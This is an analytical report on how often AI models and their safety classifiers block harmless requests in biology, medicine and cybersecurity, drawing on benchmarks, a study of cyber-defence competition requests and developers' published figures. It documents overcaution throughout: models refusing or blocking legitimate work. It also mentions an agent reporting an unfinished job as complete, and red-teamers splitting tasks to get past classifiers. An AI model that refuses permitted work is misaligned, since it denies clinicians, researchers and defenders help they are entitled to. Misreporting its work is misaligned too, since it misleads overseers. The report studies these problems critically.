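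Models may wrongly refuse harmless instructions for machines more often than harmless questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that attends to patients. The models refused an average of 11.9% of the instructions, but 44 of them refused less than 10% and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

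### Biology and chemistry

Biology has better benchmarks, partly because specialists wrote more of the questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used 144 harmless prompts written by experts with doctorates, six on each of 24 themes. Ten themes, such as biosafety rules and the evolution of pathogens, are close to dangerous subjects. The other 14 include immunology and cell biology. The researchers sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models.

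Most of the models answered more than 98% of these prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 24% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21%, the two highest rates. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 prompts on themes close to dangerous subjects (38%) and 10 of the 84 others (12%). Opus 4.7 usually refused 21 of the 60 (35%) and 7 of the 84 (8%). Both models answered most questions about basic biology, but someone who studies how pathogens evolve would have been refused much more often. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused five of the six prompts on that theme.

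Weidener and colleagues got a much higher figure for Opus 4.7 in the same month, May 2026, when it refused 77% of their benign prompts. Their prompts ask for help with designing or analysing ordinary human proteins, often including a step-by-step method, while many of the *BioTIER* prompts ask for explanations. In pooled results for four Claude models, the refusal rate also varied greatly with the task.

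| Task, all on human proteins | Benign prompts | Refused by Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 5 | 10% |
| Designing a laboratory protocol | 5 | 25% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 27% |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | 9 | 34% |
| Designing a new protein from scratch | 6 | 39% |
| Designing a protein sequence | 6 | 48% |
| Designing an enzyme | 8 | 84% |
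| Making a protein more stable | 3 | 100% |

The rate in the last row is less certain than a sample of 60 responses would suggest. Four models each answered the same three prompts five times, so the responses are far from independent. Three other prompts about stability might have given a much lower rate.

The benchmark's best feature is that each benign prompt has two counterparts that set the same task for a riskier protein. One version might involve a human protein, the next a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and the third a bacterial toxin. The Claude models refused 44% of the benign versions, 93% of the middle versions and all of the most dangerous ones. Because little changes between versions except the protein, this is good evidence that the choice of protein triggers refusals, which would be very hard to establish from real traffic. Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign prompts,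 less than half the rate for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's higher rate brought no gain in the most dangerous tier, where both models refused every prompt.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a working scientist's requests. It adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, many with data files attached, and ran them on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across the combinations. One task, which resembles antivenom research, was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin.

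The same benchmark has 46 tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin. Nearly every combination refused these tasks less often than the routine ones, probably because the routine prompts contained words like "pathogen", while the researchers had kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. The AI companies' filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. However, Wintermute and colleagues do not regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, so some of these refusals may be intended blocks of legitimate work rather than false positives.

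There is much less evidence of this kind for chemistry. *Forbidden Science* (2025) tested four models on questions about controlled substances. According to Weidener and colleagues, who cite its results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions and a Mistral model attempted them all. These models are old, and questions about drugs cover only a narrow part of chemistry.

### The 120-question test of Claude Fable 5

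In June 2026 a small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects. Each question ran in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Of the 120 questions sent to Fable 5, 43 (36%) were blocked. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so Fable 5's safeguards almost certainly caused the blocks, not the software or the wording of the prompt.

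The table adds 95% Wilson intervals, using the formula given earlier.

| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30% to 75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
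| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |

Fable 5 failed to answer 43 of the 60 questions in the top four subjects and none in the bottom four, a difference far too large to be chance. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how many phases a mixture of three chemicals can have at equilibrium. The overall rate of 36% means very little, because it depends on the mix of subjects tested. A test with one biology subject and seven like philosophy could have produced a rate of about 12%.

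The evidence is not strong for another finding the write-up emphasizes, that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would have a probability of about 0.10 under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Fable 5 was also tested on the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, and the intervals don't account for this.

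The 15 unblocked questions also don't show that Fable 5's cyber classifier was accurate. The true block rate for questions like these could still be close to 20%, and textbook questions about computer security are unlike most of a defender's work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports a high refusal rate for the same model on cybersecurity questions. The two results are compatible if the classifier mostly let textbook questions through and blocked practical tasks.

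Whether the biology blocks were false positives is also debatable. The test's title calls them that, and a question about giraffes is harmless, but Anthropic chose to block nearly all biology at launch, so the blocks were arguably intended. If so, the four virology questions that got through are more surprising than the blocks.

### Larger and later tests

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in July, reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They used eight medical benchmarks and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 20% of 1,000 questions about research abstracts. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on any text benchmark.

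The MedQA average combines very different refusal rates for basic science and clinical practice. Step 1 of the licensing exam concentrates on basic science, and later steps concentrate on patient care. The published shares imply that Fable 5 refused 205 of 679 Step 1 questions (30%, interval 27% to 34%) and 17 of 594 later ones (3%, interval 2% to 5%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern was similar in a set of specialist questions with images, where Fable 5 refused about 29% of the basic-science questions and 4% of the rest.

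One benchmark, RareBench, suggests that wrongful blocks affected doctors more than other results indicate. In it, a model must list the ten most likely rare diseases from a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, or 99.4%. The prompt described the model as an assistant to a specialist physician, so the researchers retried the refused cases without that description. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. In this second run, it refused nearly all the cases from a collection made up mostly of inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only about half of those from a smaller collection that included many autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including the length of the symptom list, but did not find what triggered the classifier.

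A professional setting may make refusals more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models running on an organisation's own computers refused more harmless prompts when told the work was for criminal law. Those refusals came from the models themselves, so a misuse classifier may behave differently.

The June and July results predate Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifier. Tests of the next model, Fable 5.1, suggest that the problem did not disappear. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published in September, reports that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the model needed a fallback for 23 of 267 tasks. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, describes refusals of both dangerous and benign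 biology tasks. Neither report repeats the earlier questions, so they can't show how much the rates fell.

Such figures can go out of date quickly. In *BioTIER*, Marshall and colleagues retested four models within two months. Three models' refusal rates on dangerous requests had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, while their rates on harmless ones had changed by only about two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more dangerous requests than before, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless ones.

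### From test questions to a professional's requests

These tests are good at showing which subjects trigger blocks, because every model gets the same questions under the same conditions. Estimating how often a professional is blocked also requires knowing how often that person asks each kind of question. Suppose nine in ten of a family doctor's requests resemble the later exam questions and one in ten resembles a RareBench case. At the July rates, Fable 5 would refuse about 13% of the doctor's requests. At the same rates, it would refuse about 51% of requests from a specialist in genetic disease whose requests are split evenly between the two kinds.

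Real requests also differ from test questions in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A doctor may paste in a patient's notes, ask a follow-up question or reword a refused request, while most of these tests send one short prompt and record the result. On several of LatchBio's benchmarks, which set longer tasks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases it had opened a file type that biologists commonly use for data on individual cells. A test that sent only the opening question would have counted many of those tasks as answered.

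## A study of real requests from cyber defenders

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, studied 2,390 AI requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this US contest, student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Each request is paired with one response from a 2024 model. The researchers counted every request as legitimate because the contest was sanctioned.

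The models refused 291 requests, 12.2% of the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues do not say whether all three models received the same requests, so differences in what the students asked could explain some of the gap.

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

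The 12.2% is a block rate on legitimate work, not a false-positive rate, because a developer might well intend to refuse some of these requests. For example, one student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train the team's "cyber athletes". The purpose was honest, but an attacker could use the same tool unchanged.

### What counted as a refusal

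The researchers counted three kinds of response as refusals: explicit denials, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance without usable detail. But Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for general readers, contradicts this by calling the 12.2% "outright refusal" and adding that counting vague answers would raise it. The published text patterns match phrases such as "I can't help", and none are designed to catch vague advice.

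Some of the patterns would also match helpful answers. A response counts as a refusal if it contains "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A good answer to a question about malware might easily contain either, so the 34.3% for malware analysis may be too high.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The patterns flagged 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, judged 35% to be refusals. The two methods agreed on 80% of responses, so the patterns wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 refusals. Because the patterns missed some refusals, Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds doesn't follow.

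The sample can't be typical of the whole dataset, since the patterns flagged only 12.2% of all responses. If the researchers drew half the sample from flagged responses and half from the rest, applying the same error rates to all 2,390 responses gives about 189 genuine refusals among the 291 flagged and about 105 among the 2,099 others. The total, 294, is almost the same as the published count, but more than a third of these refusals would be ones the patterns missed. The overall rate may therefore be about right even if the comparisons between groups are wrong.

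### How many requests lie behind the rates

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of 11 offensive terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of the others. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the size of these groups, but the rates reveal it. If x requests contained such a term, then

0.305x + 0.112(2,390 − x) = 291

This gives an x of about 121. Allowing for rounding, the best match is 36 refusals in 118 requests. The same method recovers the counts for the smaller groups, and the table includes 95% Wilson intervals.

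| Requests | Refused | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offensive term | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 | 10% to 13% |
| Offensive term | 30.5% | 36 of 118 | 23% to 39% |
| Offensive term, no statement of authorization | 28.7% | 31 of 108 | 21% to 38% |
| Offensive term and statement of authorization | 50.0% | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |

Campbell and colleagues call the 50% figure particularly striking, but it is based on ten requests. If authorization made no difference to requests with offensive terms, a gap at least as unusual as the one between 50% and 28.7% would still occur about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

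The models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of the 11 offensive terms and 11.2% of the rest. This gap is much too large to be chance, but it explains few of the refusals, since 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none of the terms. If the models had refused both groups at the lower rate, the overall refusal rate would have been 11.2% instead of 12.2%.

The comparison is also correlational. The researchers did not match requests in pairs, although the abstract describes the other requests as "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something closer to an attack than a student who doesn't, and a model might refuse that request even without the word.

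The rates by task are harder to check. The 43.8% rate for system hardening could mean 7 refusals in 16 requests, with an interval from 23% to 67%, or it could come from a much larger group. Hardening oddly has the highest rate, even though it resembles an attack less than malware analysis does. The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score but report no result, so the study can't show whether refusals lowered teams' scores.

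### What the prediction test says about the cause

To find out what triggered refusals, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict them. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another used only whether the request contained an offensive term and whether it contained a statement of authorization. They compared the classifiers by AUC, which measures how well each separates refused requests from answered ones. The first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

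Campbell and colleagues infer that the models didn't simply react to keywords but refused requests whose meaning was close to harmful content. The claim about keywords is plausible, but their low AUC is weak evidence for it. Only about 5% of requests contained an offensive term, and such a rare feature can't separate most refused requests from most answered ones, however strongly a model reacts to it. The counts implied by the published rates would give an AUC of about 0.56, so the low score mainly reflects how rare these words are.

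The high AUC for embeddings shows that refusals depended systematically on the text. Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. Among the ten requests most similar to a refused one, an average of 32.7% had also been refused, compared with 12.3% among the ten most similar to an answered one. But embeddings capture topic, phrasing and length as well as any resemblance to an attack. They could also predict the detector's mistakes, for example if it often flags helpful answers about malware as refusals. And the dataset contains no harmful requests, so the researchers could not measure how close a refused request was to one. They accept that it is still unclear what the models were reacting to.

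### Does saying "I'm authorized" make things worse?

The models refused 21.8% of requests with a statement of authorization and 11.6% of those without one. The published rates imply that about 130 requests were in the first group. The researchers identified these by searching for clear statements such as "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", and for weaker signs such as "our network" and "defender". Defender is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus software, so the search may have counted a student's question about configuring it as a statement of authorization.

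Students may also have explained themselves more often when they expected a refusal, in which case the sensitivity of the request would have caused both the explanation and the refusal. Repeated requests from the same teams weaken the evidence further. The difference would no longer be statistically significant if the multiplier in the clustering correction described earlier were above about 2.4.

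The rewriting test is better evidence. The researchers had a model remove the authorization language but keep the technical content, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, about ten fewer refusals. In the password example, Llama refused the original request, which mentioned a competition try-out, but answered a version that mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead.

However, the researchers describe rewriting requests that models had refused. If they tested only those requests, the refusal rate could hardly have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second try without any change. They report no control in which they sent the original wording again. In the appendix, they also present the test as causal evidence about offensive terms, but the instruction printed there was to keep those terms when rewriting, and they report no results for removing them.

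*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, the study of legal prompts mentioned earlier, supports the idea that claiming a role can backfire. It tested 1,000 harmless English prompts with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". Both legal roles significantly raised refusals in three of four small models. On paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, claiming to work for a supreme court raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%.

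Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations: a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or it may resemble the false claims people use in jailbreaks. The legal study gives some reason to doubt the second. Two of the models it tested refused more often after a polite claim to a legal role than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions. If they had treated the claim as a jailbreak, the explicit instruction should have led to at least as many refusals.

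### Later tests on 2026 models

No one appears to have sent the competition requests to newer models. In the closest later test, *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 430 pieces of vulnerable software. They asked each model to find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that a flaw was real, and write a working exploit. They counted the explanations as safe, along with demonstrations that security experts judged far from a usable attack.

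They also tested five of the models on 50 of the tasks with an added sentence saying that the user was on a security team, testing a client's systems, doing a lab assignment or running a benchmark. Three models' answers hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful, answering 53.4% of safe requests without the added sentence and between 37.0% and 50.7% with it. These rates fit a drop from 39 of 73 requests to between 27 and 37. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became more permissive, and its rate of correctly refusing risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. The backfire that Campbell and colleagues describe therefore seems to occur in some current models, but far from all.

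The cause of refusals has also changed. Among the closed models, which are available only through their developers, providers' content filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of refusals. Campbell and colleagues' patterns could detect only refusals written into a response, so their results provide little evidence about these filters, and the filters' false positives need to be measured separately.

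The contrast between log analysis and more offensive work seems to persist. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) had models investigate a web defacement and a ransomware attack using security logs. Claude Fable 5 refused during 5 of 93 runs, and three GPT-5.6 models never refused. On hacking-contest challenges, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106.

### Do refusals favour attackers?

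Campbell and colleagues argue that defenders bear most of the burden. Attackers can choose a model with few safeguards, train the refusals out of one or use a jailbreak, while defenders usually have to work with systems their employers approve. They expect AI agents to make this worse. A person can reword a refused question, but an agent might stop halfway through securing a system and report the job complete. Bianco (2026) makes a similar argument about current models in *The safety penalty*, published on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos. Bianco is concerned that restrictions slow the response to live attacks.

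The later tests partly support this. Saebo and colleagues tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests and succeeded at about 60% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, so attackers have a capable alternative.

Defenders can use the same models, though. Saebo and colleagues report that the AI company Hugging Face switched to open-weight models after leading models refused to help it respond to an intrusion in July 2026. A hospital with two IT staff could hardly switch models in the middle of an attack. Campbell's claim that attackers face "no equivalent constraints" is still too strong. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, so an attacker who wants to use one of them has to get past its safeguards.

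The main reply to the complaint about authorization is that a model can't check whether a user is really authorized. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asks for a test of its login page. If the model refuses everyone who says this, it is useless to real engineers, but if it believes everyone, it also helps attackers. GPT-5.6 Terra's results show what can go wrong when a model gives such claims too much weight.

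Treating a request as riskier because it mentions authorization might even be reasonable. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 malware questions is misuse, and that 6% of honest users and 30% of attackers mention authorization. A question that mentions it then has about a 1 in 200 chance of being misuse, five times the original risk. Whether attackers make such claims more often is unknown, and a dataset of only defenders can't show it. The added suspicion would still be hard on honest defenders, who would do better not to mention their authorization.

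Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect the system they have been asked to test before deciding whether to proceed, instead of trusting its address or the user's description. Irregular, an AI security company, proposes basing refusal decisions on content in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). Campbell favours having the system supply authorization as a signal separate from the prompt text. Models seem able to use such signals, at least as a reason to refuse. *SudoBench* (2026) used a judge model to review 500 cases in which agents correctly blocked an action, and found that 72% of the refusals cited the authorization information.

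Verifying the user's account may also work better than a sentence in the prompt. After OpenAI verified the account that Kassianik and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Its score on the defensive investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, so verification was probably not the only thing that changed.

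## What developers' figures and users' complaints show about deployed models

Test questions can show which subjects trigger a block, but only the developer can count how often a deployed model blocks real work. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and its successors several times between June and November 2026, and gave a figure with most of the changes. Nearly every figure counts something different, so they are hard to combine, even though they appear to show steady improvement.

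| 2026 | Change | What the figure counts | Who gained or lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches; safeguards fire in fewer than 5% of sessions | Sessions, across all users and subjects | Anyone asking about biology lost |
| July | A new cyber classifier flags more routine coding | No figure | Programmers lost |
| August | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% | Biology-related fallbacks | Patients, students and clinicians gained |
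| September | Fable 5.1 brings about 60% fewer cyber interventions | Interventions per Claude Code session | Programmers and some defenders gained |
| November | Fable 5.2 brings a reported 55% cut | Blocked requests | Probably general users; professional biologists still needed verified access |

### The launch figure

Anthropic reported in its June 9 launch post that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). It is a flag rate per session, so a session with thirty fallbacks counts the same as a session with one.

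Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it can hardly describe general use. The early testers named in the post include Stripe, a payments company, and IMC, a trading firm, whose staff have little reason to ask about pathogens. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch because of the US export controls. The model returned in July with a different cyber classifier, so its best-known figure describes a system that the public used for about three days.

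Readers can also learn very little about biologists from the figure. If nearly every biology session fell back, as Anthropic intended, and fewer than 5% of all sessions did, biology sessions were at most about 5% of the total. The low average mainly shows that few early sessions concerned biology.

Outside testers using other mixes of tasks found higher fallback rates than Anthropic reported. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. In the small test of 120 exam questions described earlier, the rate was 36%. Neither set of tasks was meant to resemble Anthropic's traffic, so these results don't contradict its figure.

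### July's unmeasured increase

Anthropic acknowledged that the July classifier would flag more benign requests during coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. It lists secure coding and debugging as benign uses that its cyber classifiers are not meant to block, so many of the additional blocks were probably false positives even under a narrow definition.

The best evidence on the size of the increase comes from Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks. It reran its benchmarks after the model returned. On APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 solved 54.8% on a single attempt, roughly 10 percentage points less than in June. Its results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged. Averaging the two kinds of work would have made the loss to programmers look smaller.

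The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many software tasks the new classifier affected. Opus 4.8, the model that took over blocked requests, solved 45.3% of the tasks by itself. Suppose that a share f of tasks newly fell back, that these tasks were of typical difficulty, and that Fable 5 then did exactly as well as Opus. With a June score of about 64.8%,

64.8(1 − f) + 45.3f = 54.8

This gives an f of about 0.51, or about half the tasks. The true share could be much lower if the classifier mostly interrupted tasks that Fable could solve and Opus could not. If every interruption turned a success into a failure, interrupting about a tenth of the tasks would explain the whole drop. Some of the drop could also be chance. Interruptions on even a tenth of tasks would be a heavy burden for a programmer, although benchmark tasks are probably harder than most daily coding.

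A model's name is therefore not enough to identify what a tester measured. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a benchmark score taken with the safeguards off describes a model the public can't use, and that one taken with them on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

### The August update

Anthropic reported in August that the update to its biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. This is a relative change, not a block rate, but it allows a rough estimate of one. If the old classifier blocked almost all biology queries, about 15% of the same queries would still fall back.

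That 15% is the rate for a topic, and the rate for a profession could be very different. Suppose that 14% of biology queries fall within the restricted areas of virology, toxicology and molecular design, and that the classifier blocks all of them and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is about 15%, but a virologist who asks only about virology is blocked every time. Almost all the blocks in this example are intended.

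Readers of the press coverage of the update could easily miss this. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported both the 85% cut and the continuing bar on virology and toxicology, but The Next Web ran the article under the headline that Anthropic "reopens biology on its top model". The headline fairly described the change for a patient with a puzzling blood test, but not for a toxicologist.

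The model that answered flagged biology questions had also changed, which a count of fallbacks does not show. At launch, these questions went to Opus 4.8. By August they went to Opus 5, a newer model, so a biologist who was blocked as often as before might still have got better answers. Anthropic's product page for the current model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications.

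### Which products benefited

The August update reduced fallbacks far more on some products than on others. Across all subjects, they fell by a reported 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (Anthropic's app for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform, where other companies build their own products.

These figures reveal roughly how much of the blocking on each product had concerned biology. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% and all other fallbacks stayed the same, then

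fall in total fallbacks = biology's earlier share × 85%

Dividing each fall by 0.85 gives biology's share before the update. The share afterwards follows from the 15% of biology fallbacks that remained.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
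| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

On Claude.ai, where many people ask about their health or homework, nearly four in five fallbacks had concerned biology. In Claude Code, only about one in five had, and most of the rest were probably about cybersecurity. A programmer who read that fallbacks had fallen by 85% would have seen a fall of only 17% in Claude Code, and debugging would have been blocked as often as before.

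The calculation assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product, but Anthropic gives the 85% only as a figure across its products. The assumption seems weakest for the developer platform, because companies that make laboratory software build on it and much of what their customers ask is still restricted. If biology fallbacks there fell by only 35%, biology's earlier share of the platform's fallbacks would have been 20% instead of 8%. The small fall in total fallbacks would then be partly due to professional biologists whose requests still triggered fallbacks.

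### September and November

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, and that interventions on medical and biology questions fell by 85%. The 85% figure almost certainly repeats the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's system card. A reader who took it for a second 85% cut would conclude that only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks remained, when the true figure was closer to 15%.

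Interventions per session is also a different measure from the sessions counted at launch, so the published percentage doesn't show how many sessions are still interrupted. Suppose 10 sessions in 100 each have five interventions. If an update reduces this to two each, interventions per session fall by 60%, but the classifier still interrupts the same 10 sessions. If the update instead stops all interventions in six of those sessions and leaves the other four unchanged, interventions fall by the same 60%, and six programmers can work without interruption.

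Without a figure for July, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the net improvement since the June launch, either. If the July classifier doubled the number of cyber interventions, the September update's 60% cut would leave 80% of the number at launch. If it tripled them, the cut would leave 20% more than at launch. The second case is unlikely, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

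For Claude Code, the August and September figures allow a rough combined estimate. Of every 100 fallbacks before August, about 20 concerned biology and 80 concerned other subjects. The August update reduced the 20 to 3. If the other 80 all concerned cybersecurity and fell by 60% in September, 32 of them remained, for a total of 35. Under these assumptions, fallbacks fell by about as much for Claude Code users as for Claude.ai users, but most of the reduction came a month later.

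The 55% cut reported for Fable 5.2 in November is in blocked requests, while the September cut is in cyber interventions in Claude Code sessions. The two therefore can't be combined to conclude that 18% of the earlier cyber interventions remain. The fall in blocked requests could also come mainly from biology or ordinary coding, in which case penetration testers would benefit little.

Anthropic still warns on the product page that Fable 5.2 reroutes many cybersecurity and biology queries, and it directs teams whose legitimate work is affected to its verification programmes. The general model therefore remained largely unavailable for professional biology from June to November, while the published percentages improved in August, September and November.

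The product page's benchmark scores show the same divide. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards for vetted users, scores 75.3%. So the safeguards seem to barely lower the score on that test. But for protein design and two cybersecurity tests, the Fable 5.2 column contains only scores from Mythos 5.2. A protein designer may not notice the small label indicating that the 85.1% there comes from Mythos 5.2, which they can't use without verification.

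### Block rates on defensive cyber work

The system card for Fable 5.1 contains the closest figures Anthropic has published to a block rate for a professional group. Anthropic sampled real traffic for two kinds of security work, had a model identify the defensive traffic, and measured how much of it each Claude model's safeguards would block.

The first measurement covered work to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic divides this work by whether the user has a program's source code or only the compiled program, or binary, because users with source code are more often defenders and those with only the binary are more often attackers. Staff collected vulnerability-finding traffic with monitoring probes, and a language model graded it in a way designed to preserve users' privacy. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5. It also did slightly better than Opus 5 had at its launch,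 but Anthropic thinks that difference is probably noise.

Much of the improvement over Fable 5 probably comes from a policy change. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of binaries. The change helps a company's own programmers, who have the source code, but not a hospital security team that has only the compiled version of a supplier's software it wants to check. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for searching binaries.

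The sample may also overstate the block rate on source-code work. Anthropic found the requests with probes, and its blocking system uses a probe to decide what to examine more closely. If these probes respond to similar signals, the sample will leave out defensive requests that look unremarkable, most of which the classifier would have allowed.

The second measurement covered a wider range of defensive work, including secure coding, patching known vulnerabilities, containing intrusions and responding to incidents. Staff sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a model to classify whether each session was purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

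A sample of traffic from older models can include Opus requests from defenders who gave up on Fable 5 after repeated blocks and would be missing from its logs. Each model was also tested on the same sessions, so changes in what people asked can't explain the differences between models. But people may give older models easier work, so the sample may underrepresent the most ambitious jobs, for which defenders most need Fable.

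A bigger limitation is the restriction to purely defensive sessions. A defender's job often includes some attacking, for example to check that a patch works. Suppose that 60% of a defender's sessions are purely defensive, 25% mix defence with some testing, and 15% are authorised attacks on the employer's own systems. If the classifier blocks 5%, 40% and 100% of these, the defender loses 28% of all sessions:

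0.60 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 100% = 28%

Measuring only purely defensive sessions would give 5%. The numbers are invented, but a rate near 100% for the last group is realistic. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them.

The measurement also covers a kind of work rather than a profession. Secure coding is part of almost every programmer's job, so if most of the sampled sessions came from ordinary programmers, a low overall rate could hide a higher one for incident responders. Separate rates for the tasks that Anthropic lists would help reveal such a difference, even without information about who the users were.

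A grader also can't always tell from one session whether work is defensive. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that the policy allowed. A grader who saw only one of these requests would probably have labelled it legitimate, so "purely defensive" is a judgement about the text and not about the user. The danger from such splitting was limited, because the testers did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

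Despite these problems, the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is informative. In Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker, the two models resisted jailbreaks about equally well, although Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive work. So at least some of Fable 5's blocks on defenders were probably unnecessary for the protection it achieved.

The same system card also reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but this result doesn't measure this burden. The test measures refusals by the model, not blocks by the classifiers. Anthropic also ran it on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity.

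### Earlier classifiers and other developers

Fable 5's launch figure is high compared with those for Anthropic's earlier systems. The 0.05% reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a share of queries, while Fable 5's figure is a share of sessions. Even if each Sonnet 4.5 session had 20 queries and no two blocks fell in the same session, 0.05% of queries would be 1% of sessions. So if Fable 5's rate was anywhere near 5%, its safeguards interrupted a share of sessions several times as large as Sonnet 4.5's did.

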